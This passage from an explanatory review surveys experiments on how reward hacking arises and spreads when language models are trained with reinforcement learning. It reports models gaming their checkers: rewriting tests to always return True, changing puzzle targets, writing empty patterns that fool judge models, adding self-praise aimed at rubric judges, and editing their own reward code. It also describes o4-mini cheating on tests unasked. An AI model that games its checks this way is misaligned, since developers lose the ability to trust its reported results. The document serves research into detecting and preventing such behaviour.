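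A square-root law, which describes normalized advantages in very large groups, fits the whole range better. With one constant fitted to all five words that started below half, it predicts 9 steps for "forgotten", 23 for "midnight", 44 for "ocean", 53 for "copper" and 76 for "Tuesday", with errors of no more than about a third. The data can't establish which law is right, because there is only one published time per word and no repeated seeds, but they suggest that takeover times for rare exploits grow faster than the logarithm of their rarity.

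For a rare word to become common, the stories may also have to change so that it fits. As "Tuesday" spread, nine other tracked words changed in frequency by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect suggests that the model had moved from atmospheric fairy tales to adventure stories, where a day of the week fits more naturally. "Copper" caused almost no such change, because a copper key or a copper-coloured leaf already fits a forest story. The need to change the type of story would make "Tuesday" harder to amplify than expected from its starting rate.

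Prime Intellect concludes that there is no rarity threshold below which an exploit is safe. The experiment supports this only for starting rates down to about one story in 640. An exploit with a starting rate of one in a million would take about 7,800 steps of this size, on average, to appear once. The experiment also used only one small model. Prime Intellect offers hosted reinforcement learning, and its post announces free training credits for readers who try similar experiments.

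### How the difficulty of the real task changes the timing

In a second set of runs, Prime Intellect gave the same model writing tasks with explicit rules, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The total reward combined a visible reward, from a program that scored compliance with these rules, and a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The researchers kept the prompts and the hidden reward fixed and changed how the program scored compliance.

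| Scoring of the visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of answers earned the hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| All rules must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule must pass | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

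The word "silver" spread fastest when the visible reward was either out of reach or already at its maximum. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between gradients. If the visible reward hardly varies between rollouts, the hidden reward determines which ones score above average. This explanation fits the broad pattern but not every row of the table. The visible reward improved more with all rules than with seven, yet "silver" became dominant 19 steps earlier with all rules. Differences of this size could also be due to chance, since the table has only one result per setting.

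The finding about easy tasks does not apply to the LeetCode loophole. The hidden word earns extra reward, so a story that contains it scores higher than the others even when they all follow the rules. Overwriting the tests earns only the same reward as solving the problem, so it has no advantage when every other rollout succeeds.

The finding about hard tasks does hold in these experiments. When Wu and Tang replaced the medium and hard LeetCode problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never reached the phase of successful exploits. Llama, which solved fewer problems, still reached it. Wu and Tang then capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, trying caps from 50 down to 10 of the 256 rollouts. With smaller caps, successful exploits appeared earlier in both models. This result is stronger evidence than the change of problems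 that genuine solutions compete with exploits, because the cap weakens the reinforcement of genuine solutions while the tasks stay the same. Wong and colleagues also found, with ten seeds, that easier problems reduced reward hacking in runs without a monitor.

A rule that conflicts with an exploit can help the model learn the exploit. When Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks, the model took up the word more readily. The rule also excluded many ordinary words, so it limited how high the visible reward could rise. In another test, Prime Intellect used a system prompt to tell the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. Use of "silver" rose sharply from step 41 with this instruction and from step 64 without it. In a three-billion-parameter version of the model, the rise came at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without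 it. The company suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely to appear, which would have accidentally raised the initial exploit rate.

The variance of the hidden reward within groups stayed near zero at first, then climbed as "silver" rose to about half of answers over roughly 20 steps. It peaked within two steps of takeoff, because the variance p(1 − p) is largest when half of the answers earn the reward. The peak therefore gives a developer almost no warning. At an exploit rate of 1 percent, the variance is only 4 percent of its maximum, and at the growth rate fitted to the common forest words, an exploit would grow from 1 percent to half of answers in 20 steps.

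### Judges with a planted bias

Hidden rewards also occur when a language model does the scoring. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a second model judges each answer against a list of criteria, and any preference the judge has for flattery or certain phrases becomes a loophole. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to plant such preferences deliberately. One judge scores the quality of the answer, and a second checks whether it has a particular feature. The training reward is

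quality score + α × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0),

with α set to 0.5 in the main runs.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench). In each run, they planted one preference, which was for specific words, phrases of blessing, explicit self-praise or a particular format. They dated onset to the first step at which two smoothed measures both crossed their thresholds: the gap between the training reward and the quality score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the preferred feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

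| Task | Preferred feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Blessings | No onset | – |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | No onset | – |

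The odds ratio measures whether successful answers tend to have the feature. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, computed over the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers. Within each task, onset came later when the ratio was lower. This pattern held when the researchers changed α to 0.3 or 1.0.

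Wang and colleagues use onset to measure how easily a model discovers a bias. However, the odds ratio can be positive only if the feature appeared in both successful and unsuccessful answers during those 60 steps. The policy had therefore already sampled all six features that later took over, and earned the bonus for them. About 400 steps or more passed between the discovery of self-praise and its onset, so the large differences in the table are differences in amplification.

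The reward formula suggests why. An answer with the feature gains the bonus α, but its reward also depends on how good such answers usually are. If self-praising answers score 0.3 lower on quality than others, a bonus of 0.5 leaves an advantage of only 0.2, and training reinforces the habit slowly. A feature that is equally common in good and bad answers keeps nearly the full bonus. How often each feature appears before training probably matters too, and the odds ratio does not measure that. With six runs, a feature that is both rare and typical of bad answers could produce the same pattern.

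After onset, every feature except the format preference on VerInstruct spread quickly, gaining at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The format preference took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent, whatever the value of α. To find out why, the researchers told the untrained model to produce each feature and tested it 300 times. It succeeded every time with the specific words, in 98.7 percent of trials with blessings and in 95 percent with self-praise, but in only 66 percent with the format. They conclude that a model exploits a bias more slowly when it has trouble producing the required pattern. GRPO's normalization could explain why α made so little difference. When the bonus accounts for most of the variation in a group's rewards, dividing by the standard deviation largely cancels the effect of the bonus's size.

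The two runs without an onset are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model might have needed many more steps to find and exploit the features, because blessings are rare in answers to instruction-following tasks and the required format is rare in answers to medical questions. The format was also hard to produce on request. Blessings were easier to produce, and on HealthBench they became dominant faster than any other feature, so the likelier obstacle for them is that the model seldom wrote one when the task gave it no reason to.

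## Experiments where the exploit was not found, and what made it reachable

### A bug in an arithmetic checker

In 2026, a researcher planted a bug in an arithmetic checker and used GRPO with that checker to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to evaluate expressions such as 25 − 12 − 18. The checker accepted both the correct answer, −5, and 55, the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found the exploit, so training could not reinforce it.

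A model is unlikely to find this exploit by accident. If it misread each minus sign 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would misread all three in a longer expression about once in 8,000 attempts. To use the bug on purpose, it would have to guess that the checker accepted such sums, which nothing in the prompt suggested.

The researcher then made three changes at once. The prompt now included the wrong answer that the checker would accept, presented as the result of a previous attempt. A worked example in the prompt showed such a number being copied. The expressions also grew to eight terms, so the model's own arithmetic failed more often. Within about five training steps, the share of answers that used the exploit rose from 0 to 100 percent and accuracy fell from 64 percent to 0. The model had stopped calculating and wrote the number from the prompt instead.

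The checker had the same bug as before, but exploiting it now required much simpler behaviour. The experiment can't separate the effects of the three changes, though the worked example probably mattered most because it demonstrated the exploit. The speed of the takeover also suggests that copying was fairly common from the first step, despite the measured rate of zero. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned a similar exploit. It was trained on mathematics problems with an answer hint in the prompt, and it learned to copy the hint and failed when the researchers removed or replaced it.

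In another run of the arithmetic experiment, the researcher tried to produce a disguised exploit. The checker now required at least four lines of working but did not verify them, so the model could earn reward by writing plausible steps and ending with the number from the prompt. The exploit rate stayed at zero except for one reading of 6 percent, and accuracy rose from 78 to 91 percent. The researcher concluded that the model never sampled the disguised exploit.

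The model may have sampled a few exploits, given the single reading of 6 percent. Competition from honest answers would explain equally well why the exploits disappeared. When four out of five answers in a group pass, GRPO gives each passing answer an advantage of only 0.5, and honest answers receive that advantage far more often than exploits do. Each result comes from a single run with one seed on the same very small model, so either outcome could be partly luck.

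### Flawed judges and answers the model rarely writes

Loopholes that nobody planted can be just as hard to reach. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied language models that judge whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches a reference answer. Some of these judges accept answers with no content, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers collected 14 such patterns. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model they planned to train, produced one of them in 19 of 174,760 answers, or about 0.011 percent.

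At that rate, a run with 256 rollouts per step would sample one of the patterns about every 36 steps, or eight times in 300 steps. In a run of that length, the model produced five such answers, and none of the patterns became common. In a separate audit, the judge from this run accepted the lone brace on 63 percent of the problems, so some of the five answers may have earned reward. The model may therefore have found an exploit that was not reinforced often enough to spread.

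### Hints that were not enough

EleutherAI gave its models more help, but they learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits. It trained Qwen3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on its collection, which had about 750 coding problems at that stage. The prompts included hints that looked like specifications, logs or error messages, from which a reader could in principle deduce the flaw in the checker. EleutherAI tried single attempts, several attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings.

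EleutherAI measured progress by the gap between the rewards from the flawed checker and a secure one. In its published run, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed checker's tests missed, so deliberate exploits spread even more slowly than the gap suggests.

The design of the problems may have slowed learning. In the LeetCode experiment, one exploit worked on every prompt, so each success made the model more likely to use it on all of them. Each of EleutherAI's checkers had its own flaw, so a reward for exploiting one checker helps with another only if the model learns a general tendency to look for flaws. The researchers suspect that Qwen3 models tend not to generalize in this way.

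They tested this idea with supervised fine-tuning, training several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and testing them on the other 13 types. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20b each found about 35 percent of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20b still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5 percent. The two models were about equally able to exploit a checker, but reinforcement learning depends on what a model does unprompted.

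This contrast supports EleutherAI's explanation but does not establish it. The fine-tuning comparison used a larger Qwen3 model than most of the reinforcement learning runs did, and the researchers had not yet trained GPT-OSS with reinforcement learning.

### A few bad examples in the fine-tuning data

Many developers fine-tune a model on another model's solutions before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues tested whether a few exploits among those solutions could lead the model to find an exploit during reinforcement learning. In their environment, Countdown-Code, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one short Python file with the numbers, the target and a blank space for the expression, and another with the test. The model returns edited versions of both files, so it can also change the target or rewrite the test.

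Of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the test with reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at solving the puzzles. Training used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt.

The researchers then fine-tuned those six models before reinforcement learning, using 15,599 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these, or roughly 190, had passed by cheating. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test to always pass, although nobody had asked it to.

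The fine-tuned models started reinforcement learning with exploit rates near zero. Most began to exploit the test within about 100 steps, though the Qwen3 models were slower. Exploits peaked at 80 to 90 percent of answers in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B but stayed below 20 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.1-8B never learned the exploit. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B, exploits stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the small number of cheating solutions caused the high exploit rate in that model.

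A model whose exploit rate starts "near zero" can still discover the exploit early. If it reproduced the fine-tuning data exactly, it would cheat in 1.2 percent of rollouts. With 32 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, that is about three exploits per step, and 95 percent of steps would contain at least one. Because o4-mini cheated on puzzles it could not solve, a model imitating it would also cheat mostly on hard puzzles. GRPO gives an exploit the greatest advantage on those puzzles because the other rollouts tend to fail.

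Khalifa and colleagues next varied the share of exploits in a fixed set of 2,000 fine-tuning examples. The table shows the approximate exploit rates that three small models then reached during reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% of examples are exploits | 10% or 20% of examples are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

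All three models took up the exploit more slowly with 5 percent contamination than with 10 or 20 percent. For Llama-3.2-3B, the contamination level affected only the speed, and the exploit rate eventually reached about 80 percent at every level.

The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B's exploit rate stayed below 20 percent after fine-tuning on about 190 exploits among 15,599 examples, but it reached 80 percent after fine-tuning on only 100 exploits among 2,000. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this result with earlier research on data poisoning, which found that a fixed number of bad examples was enough whatever the size of the dataset. A higher share should produce a higher initial exploit rate, which would explain the earlier onset. But the larger dataset contained many more honest solutions, which may have made the model better at solving the puzzles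 honestly, and so less likely to turn to the exploit.

The source of the exploit also seemed to affect its form. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's cheating, rewrote the test in almost all its exploits. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned the exploit through reinforcement learning alone, left the test unchanged and altered the target every time. One puzzle had the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57. After several failed attempts, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that the puzzle might contain an error, chose an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175. Qwen2.5-7B also failed to solve the puzzle, and replaced the test with a function that always returned True.

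Changing the target is a small step from honest work, because the model already has an expression and only has to edit one number to match it. This may be why the smaller model could discover the exploit without any examples. But the comparison is between two different models, so the fine-tuning data may not explain all of the difference. Khalifa and colleagues also don't mention repeating the experiment with different seeds.

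### How much seeding an exploit needs

Lyu and colleagues cite the Countdown-Code result as a reason for seeding their own patterns through fine-tuning. They took 2,000 correct answers the model had written and replaced some with the 14 degenerate patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, and they rotated these shares among the patterns across three seeds. After fine-tuning, they trained the model for 300 steps against seven different judges.

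The researchers predicted that the first exploit to spread would be the one with the greatest exposure, which they define as

exposure = N × p × a,

where N is the number of rollouts per step, p is the rate at which the model produces the pattern before reinforcement learning, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. For example, a pattern that the model writes in 2 percent of answers and the judge accepts on 60 percent of problems has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about three rewarded exploits per step.

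They dated onset to the first of two consecutive evaluations in which a pattern's exploit rate was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value. By this definition, at least one exploit took hold in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often took hold first in six of these runs, and the pattern that the model wrote most often did so in two. The lowest exposure of any exploit that took hold was 1.92 rewarded exploits per step. Before seeding, the combined exposure of all 14 patterns was less than 0.03, even if the judge accepted every exploit.

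The time to onset was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure, so an exploit with half the exposure took about twice as long to take hold. This matches the calculation for GRPO with ordinary group sizes, not the constant-growth law. The evidence is 12 first onsets in 300-step runs that shared three starting checkpoints. The exploits that took hold first had each earned 234 to 804 rewards before onset, so discovery was only a small part of the process.

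Seeding made no difference on easy problems, which the model usually solved. None of the 12 runs on these problems had an onset, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4. The researchers calculate that an accepted exploit receives about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

The seeding in these runs was heavy, with the 14 patterns together replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments with only two patterns, which made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples in total. The predicted pattern took hold first in all six. In three of them, the other pattern later replaced it because the judge accepted that pattern more often. Initial exposure therefore predicts which exploit spreads first, but another exploit can later replace it by earning reward more reliably.

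Fine-tuning data can introduce an exploit even if it contains no deliberate cheating. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two ways of preparing a model for rubric-based reinforcement learning on science questions. In one, the model imitated answers that a teacher had written to satisfy the rubric. In the other, called on-policy distillation, the model learned from a teacher's guidance on text the model had written itself. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of answers from the model that had imitated the teacher and 1.7 percent from the other. The flagged answers contained phrases such as claims to be correct or to meet the rubric.

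The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone. The overall score of the model that had imitated the teacher fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other model's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The teacher's answers may have referred to the rubric while also satisfying it, and reinforcement learning may then have strengthened the references without the content. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary how often such phrases appeared in the teacher's answers.

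### Describing the exploit to the model

Developers can also raise the initial exploit rate by giving a model information about an exploit without examples of its use. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested two ways of doing this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They were reproducing a 2025 Anthropic study with open models, because Anthropic had used its own models and training environments.

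Four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, two from the Olmo family and two from the GPT-OSS family, were trained on difficult programming problems. The checker had the same three loopholes as in the PRIME experiments: an object that equals anything, an early exit and an added configuration file.

In one set of runs, the system prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to exploit the checker anyway, at most settings of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The descriptions varied in detail and included subtle hints and complete code. A detailed explanation in English led to exploits most consistently in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model.

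In a comparison of six prompts with the smaller Olmo model, exploits appeared earliest when the prompt asked for them and latest when it prohibited them. In Prime Intellect's "silver" experiment, a prohibition instead led to earlier use of the hidden word. The two results are compatible because every Olmo prompt already described the exploits, so the prohibition gave the model no new idea.

In another set of runs, the researchers left the exploits out of the prompt. Instead, they first trained each model on about 70,000 artificial documents, such as news articles, blog posts and research papers, that described the exploits. This imitates a model learning about exploits from text earlier in training. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models trained on these documents mentioned one of the three exploits in 25 to 30 percent of answers, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the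 original models.

Without a description in the prompt, the models that knew about the exploits used them very rarely before reinforcement learning, and the original models never did. This was still often enough for both Olmo models to learn the exploits during reinforcement learning, with two seeds each, but neither GPT-OSS model learned them. Golechha and colleagues had to increase the group size and relax the clipping rule to get these results, as one would expect if the exploit was reachable but rare.

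A configuration error led to a third set of runs, in which models trained on the documents also received the descriptions in the prompt. All four models then learned to exploit the checker, so the GPT-OSS models could use the exploits. One difference between the two families is that the Olmo models were trained on the documents before any instruction training, whereas the GPT-OSS models had already completed their developer's full training. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 reliably learned exploits without such documents when trained on a varied set of exploitable coding environments.

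In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta and Duke University later used the same three loopholes and two sources of knowledge with other models. They trained each model for 500 GRPO steps on 1,461 hard programming problems.

| Study | Models | Exploits described in the prompt | Exploits described only in documents |
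|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo, 7B and 32B | Learned | Learned |
| Golechha and colleagues | GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | Learned | Not learned |
| Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Learned | Learned |
| Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Learned | Learned later and less often |

Llama-3.1-8B, which never exploited Countdown-Code, learned to exploit the checker under both conditions here. Whether it learned to exploit therefore depended on the environment or on how the researchers had seeded the exploit. The programming problems were much harder for the model. In the runs with descriptions in the prompt, all four models almost never passed a strict checker that lacked the loopholes, so training had few genuine solutions to reinforce instead of the exploits.

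Models given the same kind of documents also differed in which exploit they used most. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly stopped the test process early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added the configuration file. Each model's tendencies before training may have made one exploit easier to produce than another, but the experiments did not test this.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an earlier Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, examined whether documents need to describe how an exploit works. The researchers wrote artificial documents that discussed reward hacking in general terms, without demonstrating it. One set portrayed Anthropic's model Claude as always exploiting its reward when it could, and another as never doing so. The researchers trained a small Claude model on one set or the other and then taught it only a response format. They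 tested it on simple programming problems in which a program could overwrite the test function. The prompt showed the checker's code, including comments about the flaw.

The model attempted to overwrite the tests in 0.02 percent of answers without any documents, 0.09 percent after training on documents that portrayed Claude as cheating, and 0.01 percent after training on documents that portrayed it as honest. Only the model trained on the cheating documents succeeded, in 0.03 percent of answers. At that rate, a run with 256 rollouts per step would produce its first working exploit after about 13 steps on average. Training on documents that make a general claim about a model's behavior can therefore make a specific exploit frequent enough for an ordinary training run to find, at least if the prompt reveals the flaw.

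More realistic training after models had read the documents reduced test overwriting to zero or nearly zero, so documents read during pretraining may have little effect by the time reinforcement learning on code begins. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to be helpful after training on documents, then rewarded both intended solutions and exploits in a simple reinforcement learning environment. All the models exploited the reward more often. Those that had read the cheating documents also reasoned about maximizing reward much more often than the others, though such reasoning had been rare before reinforcement learning.

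Researchers studying the consequences of reward hacking sometimes combine several of these methods. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and put hints about the exploits in the prompt. A correct program fails an incorrect test, so genuine solutions were rarely rewarded. Some of the models were also trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These designs produce exploits efficiently, but they provide little evidence about how often a model would find the exploits without help.

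### Easier tasks and repeated attempts

Before researchers used documents, they tried to make rare exploits reachable by training on easier ones. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, trained language models on a series of tasks that each rewarded a more serious form of cheating. The first task rewarded agreeing with a user's political opinions, and later ones rewarded praising bad poetry and falsely reporting that a checklist was complete. After this training, the researchers tested the models on a new task in which they could edit the code that calculated their own reward, and some models did.

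McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, reran a version of this series with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They used expert iteration, which samples many answers, keeps those with a high enough reward and fine-tunes the model on them. They stopped a run if the model produced fewer than ten successful answers for a task. Two of their three runs ended after the second task because, even after the earlier training, the model almost never cheated on the third.

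The researchers then let the model try again within the same conversation, after seeing its reward and considering how to improve. On the version of the checklist task that required the most deliberate cheating, GPT-4o-mini did not cheat once in 10,240 independent attempts, which puts its rate below about 0.03 percent. With feedback and reflection, it cheated in 2 percent of conversations. Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase, because even at a rate of 0.03 percent, ten independent attempts would produce any cheating only 0.3 percent of the time. Of the four models, the one that cheated most often did so in 97 percent of conversations.

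Reflection also helped the model progress through the series of tasks. With the same total number of output tokens per task, two of the three runs that used reflection to generate training examples got through all the training tasks. In two of the three reflection runs, the trained model edited its own reward code on very rare occasions, which never happened in the runs without reflection. McKee-Reid and colleagues caution that their experiments were small. The model they trained is also two years old, and their tasks rewarded only cheating, so training never reinforced honest answers.

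Khalifa and colleagues found a recent parallel when they tested their trained models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that the models had not seen in reinforcement learning. They counted how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests had cheated, for example by returning the expected outputs. The share rose from 4 percent for the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41 percent after training on Countdown-Code. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3 percent after fine-tuning to 17 percent after reinforcement learning. On Countdown-Code, the models had learned a different exploit, altering a test or a target. If a developer trained such a model on programming problems with weak tests, the new run would start with an exploit rate far above the original model's.

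The role of in-context feedback in current training is less certain. A standard GRPO rollout contains one answer, and the model never sees the score, so it has no chance to reflect on a failure. Training that lets the model run tests and revise its program gives it that chance. But EleutherAI included feedback from first attempts in some of its Qwen3 runs, and those models still learned the exploits slowly.

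## Experiments on rollouts, temperature, learning rate and task order

Fine-tuning data, documents and hints change how often a model uses an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. For the same starting model and loophole, the training settings can also affect whether an exploit takes over and how early. In the largest study of these settings, Deng and colleagues at Google Research recorded 325 training runs under 33 recipes. The runs produced more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU hours.

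### Google's 325 training runs

The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems with one of two loopholes. In 305 runs, a program could replace the checker's run_tests() function, as in the experiment where the exploit started at 0.09 percent. In the other 20, the checker accepted any program that passed the examples in the problem statement, so a lookup table like the one in the van task earned full reward. The prompt in these 20 also asked for the most minimal code possible, which presumably made lookup tables more likely.

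The researchers ran every program against a full set of tests and labelled it as correct, an exploit or other. For the run_tests() loophole, the exploit label includes failed attempts and working solutions that came with a replacement test function too weak to catch errors. The label is stricter for the printed examples, where a program must pass every example and fail every other test to count as an exploit, so it misses some exploits. For example, a lookup table that returns 0 for unknown inputs would be labelled "other" if 0 happened to be right in one hidden test.

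Onset is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts have the exploit label. If a run never reached that threshold, the researchers used the run's length as its onset, which understates the delay for recipes where the exploit emerges slowly.

### A simulator of training

Repeating full training runs to compare recipes is expensive, so Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that replaces the language model with a table. Each row represents a training prompt and holds the probabilities that the model's answer will be correct, an exploit or something else.

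To set the starting values, the researchers sampled the untrained model 1,024 times on each of the 992 prompts with the run_tests() loophole. That produced about a million answers, roughly as many as twenty average training runs generate. If a prompt produced no exploits, they entered a small positive probability instead of zero, so in the simulator, the exploit is reachable on every prompt.

The table stores the logarithm of each outcome's probability divided by the probability of "other". Suppose a prompt starts with 20 percent correct answers, 0.1 percent exploits and 79.9 percent other. The exploit's starting value is ln(0.001/0.799), or −6.7. Training adds a shift to this fixed starting value. A shift of 3 raises the exploit rate to about 2 percent, and a shift of 7 raises it to 52 percent.

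At each simulated step, the simulator takes the prompts that the recipe schedules. For each prompt, it draws one outcome per rollout from the probabilities in that prompt's row, and the recipe sets the number of rollouts. It then assigns each outcome an advantage as GRPO does.

The simulator then spreads the effect of these outcomes to other prompts. Using a separate number for the influence of each prompt-behaviour pair on every other pair would require almost four million numbers, so the simulator gives each pair a few "sender" numbers, which describe its influence on others, and a few "receiver" numbers, which describe how others influence it. It averages the sender numbers of the sampled outcomes, weighted by their advantages, and compares the result with each pair's receiver numbers. A rewarded exploit on one prompt can therefore raise the exploit rate on prompts that were not part of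 the step.

For each prompt and behaviour, the comparison gives two values, A and b, and the signal for the next shift is

A × (shift so far) + b.

The term b is a direct push from the current step, and A makes an existing shift grow or shrink. The simulator smooths this signal over recent steps, scales it by the learning rate and adds it to the shift. The next step uses the new probabilities. The researchers fit the sender and receiver numbers to real runs by choosing the values that make the observed counts of correct answers, exploits and other outcomes most likely.

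The draws are random, so the onset differs between simulated runs. The researchers simulate each recipe 100 times and use the distribution of onsets as the forecast.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast the onset for eight recipes with the larger model, which they trained ten times with each recipe. For comparison, they split each set of ten real runs in half and used the median onset of one half to predict the median of the other, repeating the split 100 times. The table gives the average relative error.

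| Recipe for the larger model | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random task order, seed 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random task order, seed 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Prompts with the most exploits first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Prompts with the most exploits last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
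| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The simulator also ranked the recipes better than the five real runs did. The rank correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.85 for the simulator and 0.67 for the real runs. The reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, less than three runs of the larger model.

Five training runs of a recipe are a poor guide to when exploitation will begin in the next five, because onset depends heavily on chance. The effect of chance is larger for some recipes than others. Predicting one half of the runs from the other gave an error of 8.8 percent when easy prompts came first and 44.5 percent when the most exploitable prompts came last.

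The zero errors for the lower learning rate probably mean that no run reached onset, so every run got the same value. Without that easy case, the average errors are 12.9 percent for the simulator and 26.9 percent for the real runs. The way the researchers split the runs also increases the real-run error. When ten runs are divided in two, if one half is unusually early, the other is unusually late. If the halves were compared by their averages, the gap between them would be exactly twice the gap between either half and all ten runs. A forecast equal to the ten-run average would then have half the error of the real-run comparison, which is about what the simulator achieved. Its forecasts are therefore about as good as this test can measure.

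The simulator did less well at predicting early onsets, which matter most to a developer choosing a safe number of training steps. Deng and colleagues scored predictions of the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. The average penalty was 0.079 for the simulator and 0.083 for the five real runs, and the real runs did better on three of the seven recipes that had a nonzero error.

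A developer also needs to know the exploit in advance to use this method, since the simulator requires exploit labels for the reference runs and the starting model. The reward can't supply those labels, because a complete record of prompts, answers and rewards would look the same whether or not the accepted answers were correct, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Deng and colleagues got their labels from detectors and full test suites, which a developer who didn't know about the loophole would lack.

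### More rollouts per prompt

Deng and colleagues found that raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 can make exploitation start earlier. They suggest that larger groups of rollouts are more likely to contain a rare exploit, which training can then reinforce.

However, raising the rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 also raised the total from 256 to 1,024 per step, because the researchers used 16 prompts per step by default. At an initial exploit rate of 0.09 percent, that would reduce the average wait for the first exploit from about five steps to fewer than two. Saving three steps makes little difference if onset comes after 80 or more, so any larger acceleration must come from amplification. The derivation for GRPO predicts stronger amplification, because a group of 64 reinforces a rare exploit about twice as strongly as a group of 16 even when the total number of rollouts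 is fixed. A larger total also makes each update less noisy.

A cleaner test would compare 16 prompts with 64 rollouts each against 64 prompts with 16 each, which keeps the total the same. Researchers already control for the total in work on ordinary tasks. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026), for example, compares plain GRPO with a method that gives some prompts more rollouts than others, using the same total per step for both.

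Studies of ordinary RLVR show how much group size matters when the only goal is correct answers:

| Study | Group sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *DiffGate* (2026) | 4 and 16 | Cutting the size to 4 lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points |
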